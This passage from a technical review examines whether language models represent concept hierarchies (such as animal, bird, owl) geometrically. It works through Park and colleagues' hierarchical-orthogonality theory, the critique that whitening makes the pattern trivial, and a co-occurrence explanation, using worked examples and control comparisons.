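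The absorption tests don't directly answer this question, because they count a token only if a probe on the activation vectors classifies it correctly. This is fair to the SAE, which shouldn't be penalized for missing something the model may not represent, but it excludes exactly the tokens on which the specific feature may be active in the model without the general one. Most of the tests also concern spelling features such as "starts with S", which is not a broader concept that "short" falls under. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the tests to families of concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral, but it also measures how well the dictionary captures what a probe has already found.

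*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that illustrates the risk of testing on familiar words. Ravichander and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge, from a language model's vectors for two words, whether one was a kind of the other. Accuracy was above 90% when only the more general word was new to the network, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The network may have learned facts about particular words rather than a relation that the language model represents in the same way for all words.

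Invented words allow a cleaner experiment. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities and arranged them in a tree, with the members of each category sharing properties. They then trained existing models further on ordinary text mixed with sentences that described the entities' properties but never stated the categories. After this training, grouping the entities by the similarity of their activation vectors recovered the tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia 160M, which it had not done before. The models were also more likely to extend a new property to an entity in the same category than to one outside it, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left the shared properties out of the training text.

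Predicting text can therefore lead a model to group things by what they have in common. This grouping doesn't establish that a general feature is active whenever a specific one is, because entities can lie close together without a separate direction for their category. The tendency to extend properties within a category was also weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual facts more readily. If so, a model could store the properties of every member of a category without representing the category each time a member appears.

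For real concepts, the closest test comes from Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Xiong describes concepts by attributes such as "can fly" and "has fur", and finds a direction for each attribute that separates the things that have it from those that do not. A concept's profile records how strongly its vectors point in each of these directions. "Owl" should fall under "bird" if it strongly expresses the attributes that are prominent in "bird". The inclusion score is a weighted average,

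inclusion of A in B = Σ wₘ sₘ / Σ wₘ,

where wₘ measures how prominent attribute m is in B, and sₘ, between 0 and 1, how strongly A expresses it.

Xiong compared these scores with WordNet using F1, which penalizes both missed and false links and is 100 when there are neither. For animals in Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 77.1, compared with 66.7 for a simpler method based on averages and 47.3 for random directions. It beat the simpler method in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, all except plants in Mistral 7B. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* likewise found that the parent can largely be recovered from the child's vector in the middle layers.

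These are the best results for implication in the model, but they leave it untested on individual tokens. Xiong obtained one vector per concept by averaging over the words that name it, without placing those words in different sentences. A weighted average can also be high when some of the parent's attributes are missing, so "penguin" can fall under "bird" without "can fly". The scores show that a child's vector usually contains much of what characterizes its parent, but not whether the model represents "animal" on every owl token or whether the parent contributes the same vector to each of its children.

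## Orthogonality between a general concept and what a specific one adds

Xiong's method compares profiles of attributes, so "owl" can score well under "animal" even if owls, trout and horses share no single animal vector. Park and colleagues made a more specific prediction, hierarchical orthogonality, that the bird vector is the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. They derived this from a rule about what should count as a concept vector, then tested it on two language models.

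### What a concept vector may change

The theory covers only the model's last step, the scoring of vocabulary words. Suppose someone adds a vector v to the final activation vector. The odds between two words then change by

change in log [P(owl) / P(trout)] = v · (γ(owl) − γ(trout)).

The preceding text does not appear on the right-hand side, so the unembedding vectors alone determine what adding v does.

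Park and colleagues define each concept by the set of words that have it. "Bird" falls under "animal" because every bird word is also an animal word. A choice between two concepts falls under a third if both options do, so "bird or fish" falls under "animal" and "oak or pine" falls under "not animal". Two concepts are causally separable if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. For example, a noun can be English or French whether it refers to a man or a woman.

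The animal vector must make animal words more probable relative to other words, but leave unchanged every choice that is causally separable from "animal" or that falls under "animal" or "not animal". It may therefore raise the probability of both "owl" and "trout" relative to "hammer", but not that of "owl" relative to "trout". This is a definition, and a model need not have a vector that meets it.

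### Why a concept has a length

If a vector satisfies the rule, so does a vector twice as long, so the rule determines only a direction, not a length. Park and colleagues found a natural length by comparing words. The animal direction must not change the odds of "owl" relative to "trout", so by the formula above it must have the same dot product with both words' unembedding vectors. The same is true for any two animal words and any two non-animal words, so all animal words share one value along the direction and all other words share a lower one.

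Subtracting one fixed vector from every unembedding vector moves the origin so that the lower value becomes zero. This shifts all the scores equally, so the predictions don't change. Every animal word then has the same positive value, b, which becomes the length of the animal vector.

In this idealized picture, "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and an ostrich is as much a bird as a robin, although people are slower to confirm that ostriches are birds. But Park and colleagues expect the words' values in a trained model to scatter around b and around zero, with the two groups still well separated.

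Once concepts have lengths, subtracting one from another is meaningful. For example, the bird vector minus the mammal vector represents the choice between birds and mammals. If concepts were only directions, the difference would depend on arbitrarily chosen lengths.

### The causal inner product

The angle between two concepts also depends on the choice of coordinates, which the model's predictions do not determine. For example, the unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every unembedding vector and halve the first entry of every activation vector, all dot products between the two kinds of vector stay the same, so the model's predictions do not change. But the two unembedding vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6 instead of 0.

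Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. Their causal inner product puts causally separable concepts at right angles and gives a concept the same vector among activations as among unembeddings. For gender, for example, the activation vector after "She is the" minus the one after "He is the" should match the unembedding vector of "queen" minus that of "king".

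In practice, they estimate the causal inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector, and the covariance matrix Cov(γ) describes how widely the vectors spread in every direction. Whitening makes the spread equal in all directions, even if it was ten times as wide in one as in another. The activation vectors are rescaled in reverse, so the predictions stay the same. Subtracting the average puts a typical word near zero along any given direction, which approximates the origin that the theory requires.

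### Four right angles

The refinement for "bird" is the bird vector minus the animal vector. Adding it makes bird words more likely relative to other animal words but does not change the odds between any two non-animal words. It therefore represents the choice between birds and other animals. That choice falls under "animal", so adding the animal vector must not affect it. The animal vector and the refinement are therefore orthogonal under the causal inner product.

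Park and colleagues derive three more right angles from the same rule.

| Vectors at right angles | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A parent and a child's refinement | animal, and mammal − animal | Adding "animal" must not change the odds between mammals and other animals. |
| A parent and the difference between two children | animal, and bird − mammal | Both refinements are at right angles to "animal", so their difference is too. |
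| The difference between two general concepts and the difference between two children of one of them | animal − plant, and bird − mammal | Birds and mammals are all non-plants, so adding "plant" must not change the odds between them either. |
| Refinements at successive levels | mammal − animal, and dog − mammal | The choice between dogs and other mammals falls under both "mammal" and "animal". |

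Suppose the animal vector has length 3 and the bird refinement has length 4. In coordinates, "animal" is (3, 0), the refinement is (0, 4), and their sum, "bird", is (3, 4). The bird vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and its cosine with the animal vector is 3/5, or 0.6. The parent and child vectors are therefore far from orthogonal, even though the parent is orthogonal to what the child adds.

Each further level makes the vector longer. If "owl" adds a refinement of length 12, its vector has length 13, with a cosine of 0.38 to "bird" and 0.23 to "animal". Sibling vectors are similar because they contain the same parent vector. If "mammal" also has a refinement of length 4, at right angles to the one for "bird", the cosine between "bird" and "mammal" is 9/25, or 0.36.

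The rule guarantees that adding "animal" leaves the odds between birds and fish unchanged. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, state it in reverse: steering from bird to fish should not change the probability of "animal" at all. This is close but not exact, because such a step leaves the animal component of the activation vector unchanged but can still change the probability. Suppose "trout", "owl" and "hammer" are equally likely, which gives "animal" a probability of 0.67. A step towards fish that doubles the odds of "trout" against "hammer" and halves those of "owl" raises it to 0.71.

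Park and colleagues inferred that sparse autoencoder latents for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have strongly overlapping vectors, which may be hard to tell apart, whereas latents for "animal" and for what "mammal" and "bird" each add to it would separate cleanly. A Matryoshka dictionary assumes the second arrangement.

### Why siblings form a simplex

A simplex is the simplest solid shape in a given number of dimensions, such as a triangle in two or a tetrahedron in three. Park and colleagues show that sibling concepts form the corners of a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for "bird", "fish" and "mammal" lay on a single line, no step along it could make "mammal" more probable while leaving the odds between "bird" and "fish" unchanged. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle, and by the same reasoning four siblings form a tetrahedron.

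Each side of the triangle is the difference between two siblings, so it is at right angles to the animal vector. All three corners therefore have the same component along that vector.

The triangle alone is weak evidence, because almost any three vectors form one. The prediction that words cluster at the corners, with bird words at one and fish words at another, is more informative. Park, the paper's first author, acknowledged in a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

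### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma 2B, an earlier small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 entries. They used the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that had at least 50 words in this vocabulary, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms.

To estimate a concept's vector, they looked for a direction along which its words have nearly the same value and stand well apart from zero. They used a form of linear discriminant analysis:

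direction of concept w ∝ Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w),

where g_w is the whitened unembedding vector of a random word from the concept. The average gives a starting direction, and the inverse covariance reduces the weight of directions in which the concept's own words differ. The length is the words' average value along the result. Since there are often far fewer words than dimensions, the researchers used a stabilized estimate of the covariance and a generalized inverse. The plain average also worked as an estimate, but the words scattered more widely around it.

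The researchers first checked whether such vectors exist. For each concept, they estimated the vector from 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members projected to near 1 and random words to near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also projected to near 0.

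One animal vector fits many animal words that were not used to estimate it, which is good evidence for a shared part, at least among unembedding vectors. A stricter test would hold out a whole category, such as birds, since the vector may fit "owl" only because "hawk" and "eagle" were used to estimate it.

The next check was whether a parent's vector affects choices among its children. The table gives the average change in log odds across word pairs, followed by the standard deviation.

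| Vector added | Change for the choice it represents | Change for a choice that falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages agree with the theory. Adding the plant-to-animal vector multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, and on average barely changes the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word. Individual pairs fit less well, because a change of 1.22 in the log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. The vectors also came from the complete word sets, including the words in these pairs. Because the change does not depend on the text, the result follows from the unembedding vectors and shows nothing about how the model processes a sentence.

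### Controls for the right angle

The cosine between refinement and parent was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as predicted. Whether this is evidence of a hierarchy depends on what cosine unrelated concepts would give, since random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Park agreed with critics that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described the controls added in a second version of the paper.

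One control replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0 because subtracting an unrelated vector makes the cosine with that vector negative. For example, if "bird" and "hammer" have vectors of equal length at right angles, then "bird" minus "hammer" has a cosine of −0.71 with "hammer". The cosine is 0 only if the child contains the full parent vector, so high dimensions alone don't explain the near-zero cosine for actual parents.

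Another control kept the WordNet sets but shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. The set for "mammal" might then contain the vectors for dog, sandwich and running, and the set for "animal" those three plus the vectors for France, scientist and diamond. The refinement was still at right angles to the parent, even though these sets are meaningless. The overlap between the sets is enough to produce the right angle. Suppose the six words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of child and parent is 1/6, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. The refinement is the child minus the parent, so its dot product with the parent is 0.

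To reduce this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine stayed close to 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. They concluded that the right angle reflects meaning as well as overlapping sets of words.

The evidence for hierarchical orthogonality in this experiment is largely the gap between cosines of 0 and −0.2. The gap is real, at about ten times the typical cosine of random vectors. But the split did not remove the overlap between samples. About 70% of the words in a child's sample still appear in its parent's, which moves the shuffled vectors' cosines towards 0. Estimating the parent without any of the child's words would separate the effect of meaning from that of overlap more clearly.

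The right angle between refinements at successive levels passed the same controls. The verb hierarchy gave similar results, as did the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3 8B, a larger model from Meta. When the researchers centered Gemma's unembedding vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines were no longer close to 0, so the right angle exists only in whitened coordinates. Nava and Wyart accept that the pattern is real but attribute it to which words occur near each other in text.

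### Language families

Languages form a hierarchy outside WordNet, in which Dutch is a Germanic language and Italian a Romance one. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took translated words from a bilingual lexicon and Google Translate, kept those that were single tokens, and whitened the unembedding vectors as Park and colleagues had.

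In all three models, the four languages of a family formed a shape like a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction for the family. More similar languages were closer together, so the corners were not evenly spaced. The theory allows this because it requires a simplex but not a regular one.

This extends the pattern to a different kind of concept, but the evidence is weaker than for WordNet. Marinov and colleagues show the right angle in projection plots, but without comparisons to shuffled sets or random parents, which would help to interpret it. A language family's words include those of its member languages, so overlap could contribute to the angle here too. Some of the similarity between languages may come from spelling. For instance, German capitalizes its nouns, and its directions overlapped with those for capitalization.

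### A stricter definition for dictionaries

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned the idea into a condition on a whole dictionary. They assign every dictionary vector to a level of a hierarchy and call the dictionary conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever dᵢ and dⱼ are at different levels.

The definition is described as a paraphrase of the one by Park and colleagues, but it is stricter because it requires every pair of vectors at different levels to be at right angles, whether or not the concepts are related. For example, "animal" must be at right angles to "oak" as well as to anything below "animal". Vectors at the same level may overlap.

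If the dictionary contains full concept vectors, the two theories contradict each other. "Animal" and "bird" are at different levels, so conditional orthogonality requires their cosine to be 0, but in the worked example it is 0.6. The theories can agree only if the dictionary's entries below the top level are refinements. In a perfect tree, the stricter condition then follows from the rule about concept vectors. Oaks and other trees are all non-birds and non-animals, so neither the bird vector nor the animal vector may change the odds between them. The refinement for "bird" is therefore orthogonal to the refinement for "oak".

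The argument fails when categories overlap but neither contains the other. Some mammals are sea animals and others are not, so adding the sea-animal vector should make "dolphin" more likely relative to "horse". The vector is then not orthogonal to the refinement that separates dolphins from other mammals, even if the two are at different levels. A dictionary that enforced conditional orthogonality would have to misrepresent one of them.

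### From unembedding vectors to activations

Park and colleagues tested only unembedding vectors, and the angles between activation vectors may be different. Sparse autoencoders usually work on activation vectors from earlier layers, without this whitening. Park and colleagues note that their method for finding the right coordinates works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of internal layers open.

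The requirement of 50 single-token words also excludes most specific concepts, so the tested hierarchy under "animal" stops at groups such as carnivores and even-toed ungulates, well above "owl". Where WordNet gives a concept several parents, the researchers used only one to compute the refinement. The results therefore don't test whether "dolphin" can contain both a mammal vector and a sea-animal vector.

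Some evidence points to similar angles inside models. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) represented each concept in vision and language models by the average vector of its members. They found an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child and about 0 between parent and refinement, and the pattern was the same at every layer. On these figures, the parent and the refinement contribute about equally to the child's length.

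The refinements of siblings had a cosine of about −0.30, so they pointed partly away from each other. Shang and colleagues interpret this as helping the model tell siblings apart, but averaging could also produce it. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the refinements must sum to zero, and with four evenly spaced children, any two refinements would have a cosine of −0.33. If the parent's average includes the child's own members, that overlap can also help produce the right angle between the parent's vector and the child's refinement, as it did with the shuffled words.

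## Whether the orthogonality could arise without a hierarchy in the model

Overlapping averages can produce a right angle even between meaningless concepts. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) went further in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, where they argued that the geometry appears for practically any set of words once researchers whiten the vectors. Nava and Wyart explain the geometry by co-occurrence, or how often words appear near each other in text.

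### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code, with the same settings, on concepts that they thought should give a different result. One test used a word list from ChatGPT that divides emotion words into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other used five nonsense categories of about a hundred words each, including one that contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" and one that contains "sandwich", "rainbow" and "monocle". An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, had reported both tests.

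In the plots, the nonsense categories formed a simplex and showed the same right angles, much like the animal categories. A further test kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, like those of a model before training. After whitening, the same shapes appeared. Golechha and colleagues concluded that Park and colleagues' results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

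The nonsense result arises because a vector that gives a hundred words the same value only has to satisfy a hundred linear equations. It has 2,048 entries to adjust, so a solution almost always exists. Any hundred words can therefore appear to share a concept, as long as the plot shows the same words that determined the vector. Park and colleagues used all the available words to estimate the vectors for their plots of animals, so those plots cannot be used to tell a real category from a nonsense list. A commenter on Golechha and colleagues' post pointed out that, in the plot of "animal" and "mammal", the mammal words also help determine the animal vector, so they are bound to score highly on both.

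The emotion test is less convincing. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis, because joy and sadness are opposites, but the words were spread around 0. However, Park and colleagues' theory does not give opposites opposite vectors. The sadness vector separates sad words from all other words, so "bliss" should have the value 0 along it, as "hammer" does. Golechha and colleagues also objected that a model can't be steered both ways along one direction if opposites look orthogonal, but one can steer from sadness to joy by adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector.

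The plot's axis complicates this slightly because, according to the same reader, the code appears to remove from the child's vector whatever it shares with the parent's. If the axis lacks the general emotion part, the theory predicts that joy words fall somewhat below 0, by an amount that depends on the length of the emotion vector. The plots alone are not enough to tell whether the observed spread fits this prediction.

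### What whitening guarantees

The theoretical argument starts with a model that has no more tokens than dimensions, where whitening puts the tokens' vectors at right angles to one another, apart from a small effect of subtracting the average. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be at right angles. Golechha and colleagues argue that most of them will still be nearly orthogonal, because the cosine between random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.02 for Gemma. They would count a right angle as evidence only if the cosine were clearly smaller than that.

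They also point out that the definition of the causal inner product allows this, since it requires causally separable concepts to be orthogonal but does not rule out orthogonality between other concepts.

Whitening gives the word vectors a variance of 1 in all 2,048 directions, so the squared dot product of two randomly chosen words averages 2,048, and so does the squared length of a word's vector. If the lengths are similar, the typical cosine is therefore about 0.02, which is nearly orthogonal, whether or not the model is trained.

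But this is an average over about 33 billion pairs of tokens. A thousand animal words form about 500,000 pairs, or 0.0015% of the total, so they could be quite similar to one another without changing the average much. Whitening makes "owl" nearly orthogonal to a typical token, but not necessarily to "trout". Whether the objection succeeds depends on how similar related words are after whitening.

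### An invented taxonomy of six tokens

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the objection with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They divide the bleggs further, calling a a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". These categories are arbitrary, and no model has learned them.

If we ignore the subtraction of the average, whitening gives each token an axis of its own. We can take a concept's vector to be the average of its tokens' vectors:

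blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0).

The dot product of the refinement with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The invented taxonomy therefore satisfies hierarchical orthogonality exactly.

The post writes "blegg" as the sum of its three tokens, which makes the dot product −2, so the example fails. The example works if "blegg" is the average of the tokens instead. The average is also the correct choice under Park and colleagues' rule, which sets the length of a concept's vector to the value its words share along its direction. Here that value is 1/√3, and a vector of that length pointing equally along a, b and c is the average.

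It also shows why one of Park and colleagues' controls, the randomly chosen parent, is not enough. If we replace "blegg" with the wrong parent, "rube", we get

rube = (0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

lant − rube = (1, 0, 0, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3).

The dot product of this difference with "rube" is −1/3, and the vectors have lengths of 1.15 and 0.58, so the cosine is −0.5. An invented taxonomy therefore gives a cosine of 0 for the correct parent and −0.5 for a wrong one. The control shows that the right angle depends on the child's words being among the parent's, as they are in any nested word lists.

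### Controls that can answer the objection

A useful control must give a different result for words that have nothing in common. One option is to estimate the parent and child from different samples of words. Suppose all words are at right angles to one another and have equal lengths, as the objection supposes. If the parent's sample is r times as large as the child's and contains a share s of the child's sample, the cosine between refinement and parent is

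cosine = −(1 − s) / √(r + 1 − 2s).

When the parent's sample contains all of the child's words, s is 1 and the cosine is 0. When each sample is drawn independently and contains 70% of its concept's words, s is about 0.7, and the cosine is −0.19 for a parent three times as large as its child.

This is close to the cosine of −0.2 for Park and colleagues' shuffled vectors, so those vectors fit the objection, but Gemma's real vectors, with a cosine near 0, do not. This is probably because real animal words share a component, so different samples of them have similar averages and leaving out a few words changes the average little.

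The comparison would be much sharper if the samples had no words in common. Under the objection, the formula would then give the same parent and child a cosine of −0.5, a much larger gap than the one Park and colleagues had.

The final version of Park and colleagues' paper includes other comparisons in which real and shuffled vectors differ. The table gives their results for Gemma's noun concepts.

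| What they measured | Shuffled vectors | Gemma's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of refinement and parent, all words used | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, with independent 70% samples | about −0.2 | near 0 |
| Held-out members' value along the concept's vector, where 1 is expected | near 0 | near 1 |
| Similarity of sibling concepts | near 0 | clearly positive |

The top row supports Golechha and colleagues, since the right angle appears whether or not the categories are meaningful, but the other rows do not. Nonsense categories can look coherent when a vector is tested on the same words it was fitted to. Testing on held-out words rules this out, because a vector fitted to "toaster" and "penguin" would fit a new word from the same list only by chance.

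The comparison of sibling concepts is the hardest result to reconcile with the objection. "Bird" and "mammal" should be similar if both contain the animal vector, even though their word lists hardly overlap, whereas "lant" and "nant" are at right angles, as any two unrelated tokens would be. In Gemma, concepts closer together in WordNet were more similar. After shuffling, only concepts whose word lists were nested, such as "animal" and "mammal", remained similar.

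These controls still don't test whether a subdivision is meaningful. If we divided the animal words by first letter, each group would still contain the animal component, so its refinement would probably be orthogonal to "animal" even though the groups are meaningless. Orthogonality is therefore evidence that the words belong under "animal", but not that "mammal" is a better subdivision than "animals from A to M". The held-out words are better evidence for that, because a vector for animals from A to M should not fit new words from that group much better than it fits "zebra".

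Comparisons between models also suggest that the arrangement of concepts is learned. Shang and colleagues compared the difference between two concepts' vectors, such as "dog" minus "cat", across whitened models. They aligned each pair of models with a single rotation or reflection, fitted on other data. The average cosine between matching differences was 0.91 for pairs of language models. In a similar test on individual captions, trained language models scored about 0.73 and untrained networks close to 0. The untrained networks had the same high dimension and whitening, so neither can explain the agreement. However, these comparisons cover differences between concepts in general and do not test refinements separately.

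### How WordNet distance affects co-occurrence

If training produces the geometry, the question is what in the training text produces it. Nava and Wyart start from word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it. Earlier work had shown that such vectors can be calculated almost directly from a table of co-occurrence counts. For words i and j, each entry of the table that Nava and Wyart use is

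M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 if they meet as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they meet twice as often, and never more than 2. The word vectors are then chosen so that the dot product of any two is as close as possible to their entry in the table.

The central assumption is that M depends, on average, only on how many links separate two words in WordNet, and falls as that number grows. For example, "tree" and "plant" should appear near each other more often than "tree" and "organism". Nava and Wyart checked this on the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They kept only nouns listed in WordNet and counted pairs up to 16 nouns apart, giving closer pairs more weight. WordNet allows a concept several parents, so they kept only the deepest one to make the hierarchy a tree.

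The average fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d).

On this curve, words one link apart have an M of 0.57, which means they appear together 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The figure falls to about 1.2 times at two links and only 1.05 at three. The decline also appeared among pairs whose closest common ancestor was at the same depth, so it is not merely a sign that specific words tend to share specific ancestors.

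### Why coarse distinctions come first

Principal components describe the shape that such vectors form by the directions in which they spread, starting with the widest. Each component assigns a weight to every word, and words whose weights have opposite signs lie on opposite sides. A component's eigenvalue measures how much of the spread is along that component.

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about a tree in which every concept above the bottom level has two children. One is that if M depends only on distance, each component can be chosen so that it either gives all words at the same level the same weight, or contrasts the two branches below a single concept and gives every other word a weight of 0. This follows from symmetry, because swapping two sibling branches leaves all distances unchanged.

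The other theorem orders the components by eigenvalue, provided that f is positive and falls with distance. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a component in which all the words have the same sign. Among the components that contrast branches, the main component for a higher split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for any lower split. Plants and animals therefore separate before birds and fish. The result also holds for trees with three or more children per concept, but only approximately for irregular trees.

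A tree of seven words makes the calculation concrete. "Organism" has the children "plant" and "animal". "Flower" and "tree" fall under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Consider the contrast that gives "bird" a weight of 1, "fish" a weight of −1 and all other words 0. To find its eigenvalue, multiply the weights by the table of M values. "Bird" is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from "fish", so the result for "bird" is

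f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80.

The result for "fish" is −1.80. For every other word it is 0, because "bird" and "fish" are equally far from it and their contributions cancel. Multiplication only scales the weights by 1.80, which is the eigenvalue.

For the split between plants and animals, the weights are 1 for "animal", 0.87 for "bird" and "fish", and the same numbers with a minus sign for the plant words. The result for "animal" is

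1.967 + 2 · 0.87 · 0.572 − 0.166 − 2 · 0.87 · 0.048 = 2.71.

The broad distinction between animals and other things accounts for more of the spread than the distinction between birds and fish. "Animal", "bird" and "fish" often appear near one another, so they reinforce one another along the broad contrast, while "bird" against "fish" has only one word on each side. This happens even though the assumption about which words appear together doesn't refer to categories.

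| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Animal words against plant words | 2.71 |
| "Bird" against "fish" | 1.80 |
| "Flower" against "tree" | 1.80 |
| "Organism" against the four most specific words | 1.73 |

The two remaining components have eigenvalues of 1.20 and 1.06. The contrast between general and specific words has an eigenvalue of 1.73, just below those of the finer splits, so a little noise in real text could mix them. The two finer splits have equal eigenvalues and can mix even without noise. The order is therefore more reliable for groups of components than for individual ones. It is also relevant to what a Matryoshka dictionary would learn first, because its smallest dictionary must account for as much of the activation vectors as it can.

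The idea that learning favours coarse distinctions predates large language models. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli set out a mathematical theory of it in 2013 and 2019. They studied simple networks that learn to predict the properties of items in a taxonomy, such as whether a canary can fly. These networks separate plants from animals early in training and birds from fish later. This pattern, known as progressive differentiation, also appears in children's learning. Nava and Wyart's result concerns the finished vectors rather than the order of learning. Coarse distinctions are larger than fine ones in these vectors, and Nava and Wyart derive this from plain text, without a list of properties for the network to predict.

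### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction at scale, Nava and Wyart searched WordNet for 15-word subtrees, each with a root concept and three levels below it, where every concept above the bottom level has two chosen children. Only 21 root concepts had enough suitable descendants, partly because every word had to be a single token in Gemma's vocabulary and have one clearly preferred meaning. They sampled up to 5,000 subtrees per root.

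For each subtree, they compared the leading components predicted by the fitted curve with those of the real vectors. Their score is 1 if the two sets of first k components span the same space, and averages k/15 if the spaces are unrelated. Comparing whole spaces avoids lowering the score just because components of similar size have mixed with each other.

Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than vectors shuffled across the vocabulary. They also matched it better than vectors in a stricter control, which were shuffled only within each subtree, so that "bird" might take the place of "plant". This control keeps the same 15 vectors and their similarities, and changes only their places in the tree. With smaller subtrees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and for most of them the real arrangement also matched better than the shuffled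 one.

The word2vec result is less informative than the Gemma result, because Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors from the same co-occurrence table they had fitted the curve to. It confirms that distance summarizes the table well enough, even in individual subtrees. Gemma's vectors come from training on next-token prediction with different text, so they are a real test of the curve, and they agree with it.

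The result also held for Gemma's unwhitened vectors after their average was subtracted. This answers Golechha and colleagues' suspicion about whitening, at least for the order of the components. But the right angle between parent and refinement does require whitening, according to Park and colleagues. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the match was much weaker, though still better than in the shuffled controls.

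None of these tests shows that co-occurrence caused Gemma's geometry. The theorems apply to any vectors whose similarity falls with WordNet distance, whatever the reason. "Owl" and "hawk" might have similar vectors because they can fill the same gap in a sentence, even if they seldom appear together. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models on text edited to change one pattern and keep the other.

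### The right angle without a language model

Nava and Wyart also tested whether their account reproduces Park and colleagues' central measurement. They built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve, with 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma, and estimated concept vectors exactly as Park and colleagues had.

The refinements were again nearly at right angles to their parents. With randomly chosen parents or shuffled vectors, the cosines moved away from 0, as they had for Gemma. The artificial vectors varied more than Gemma's but showed the same overall pattern.

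In the seven-word tree, such vectors are nearly orthogonal. If a concept's vector is the average over the concept and everything below it, the refinement for "animal" has a cosine of −0.02 with "organism", and the refinement for "bird" has a cosine of −0.04 with "animal". Co-occurrence therefore predicts small departures from orthogonality even without noise, whereas under Park and colleagues' theory the cosine should be exactly 0 and any departure is an imperfection.

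The claim that co-occurrence alone produces the right angle needs some qualification, because the artificial vectors come from a smooth curve applied to distances in WordNet, which builds the tree into them. The experiment shows that tree-shaped similarity is enough to produce the right angle without a language model. Raw counts from Wikipedia might not produce it, because they scatter around the curve. Running the same measurement on the word2vec vectors would show whether they do.

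### Whether a statistical origin matters

Golechha and colleagues' argument and Nava and Wyart's explanation undermine different inferences. If the right angle appeared for any choice of words, measuring it would reveal nothing about the model. This applies to the plots and to cosines calculated from all the words, but not to the results for held-out words, siblings or the order of the components, which all change when the vectors are shuffled.

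If co-occurrence explains the geometry, a model could have acquired it just by learning which words occur together. The measurements would still be valid, but the common reading that models arrange their vectors this way because it is useful would not. That reading follows easily from Park and colleagues' derivation of the right angle, which starts from the requirement that a concept vector change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart write that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

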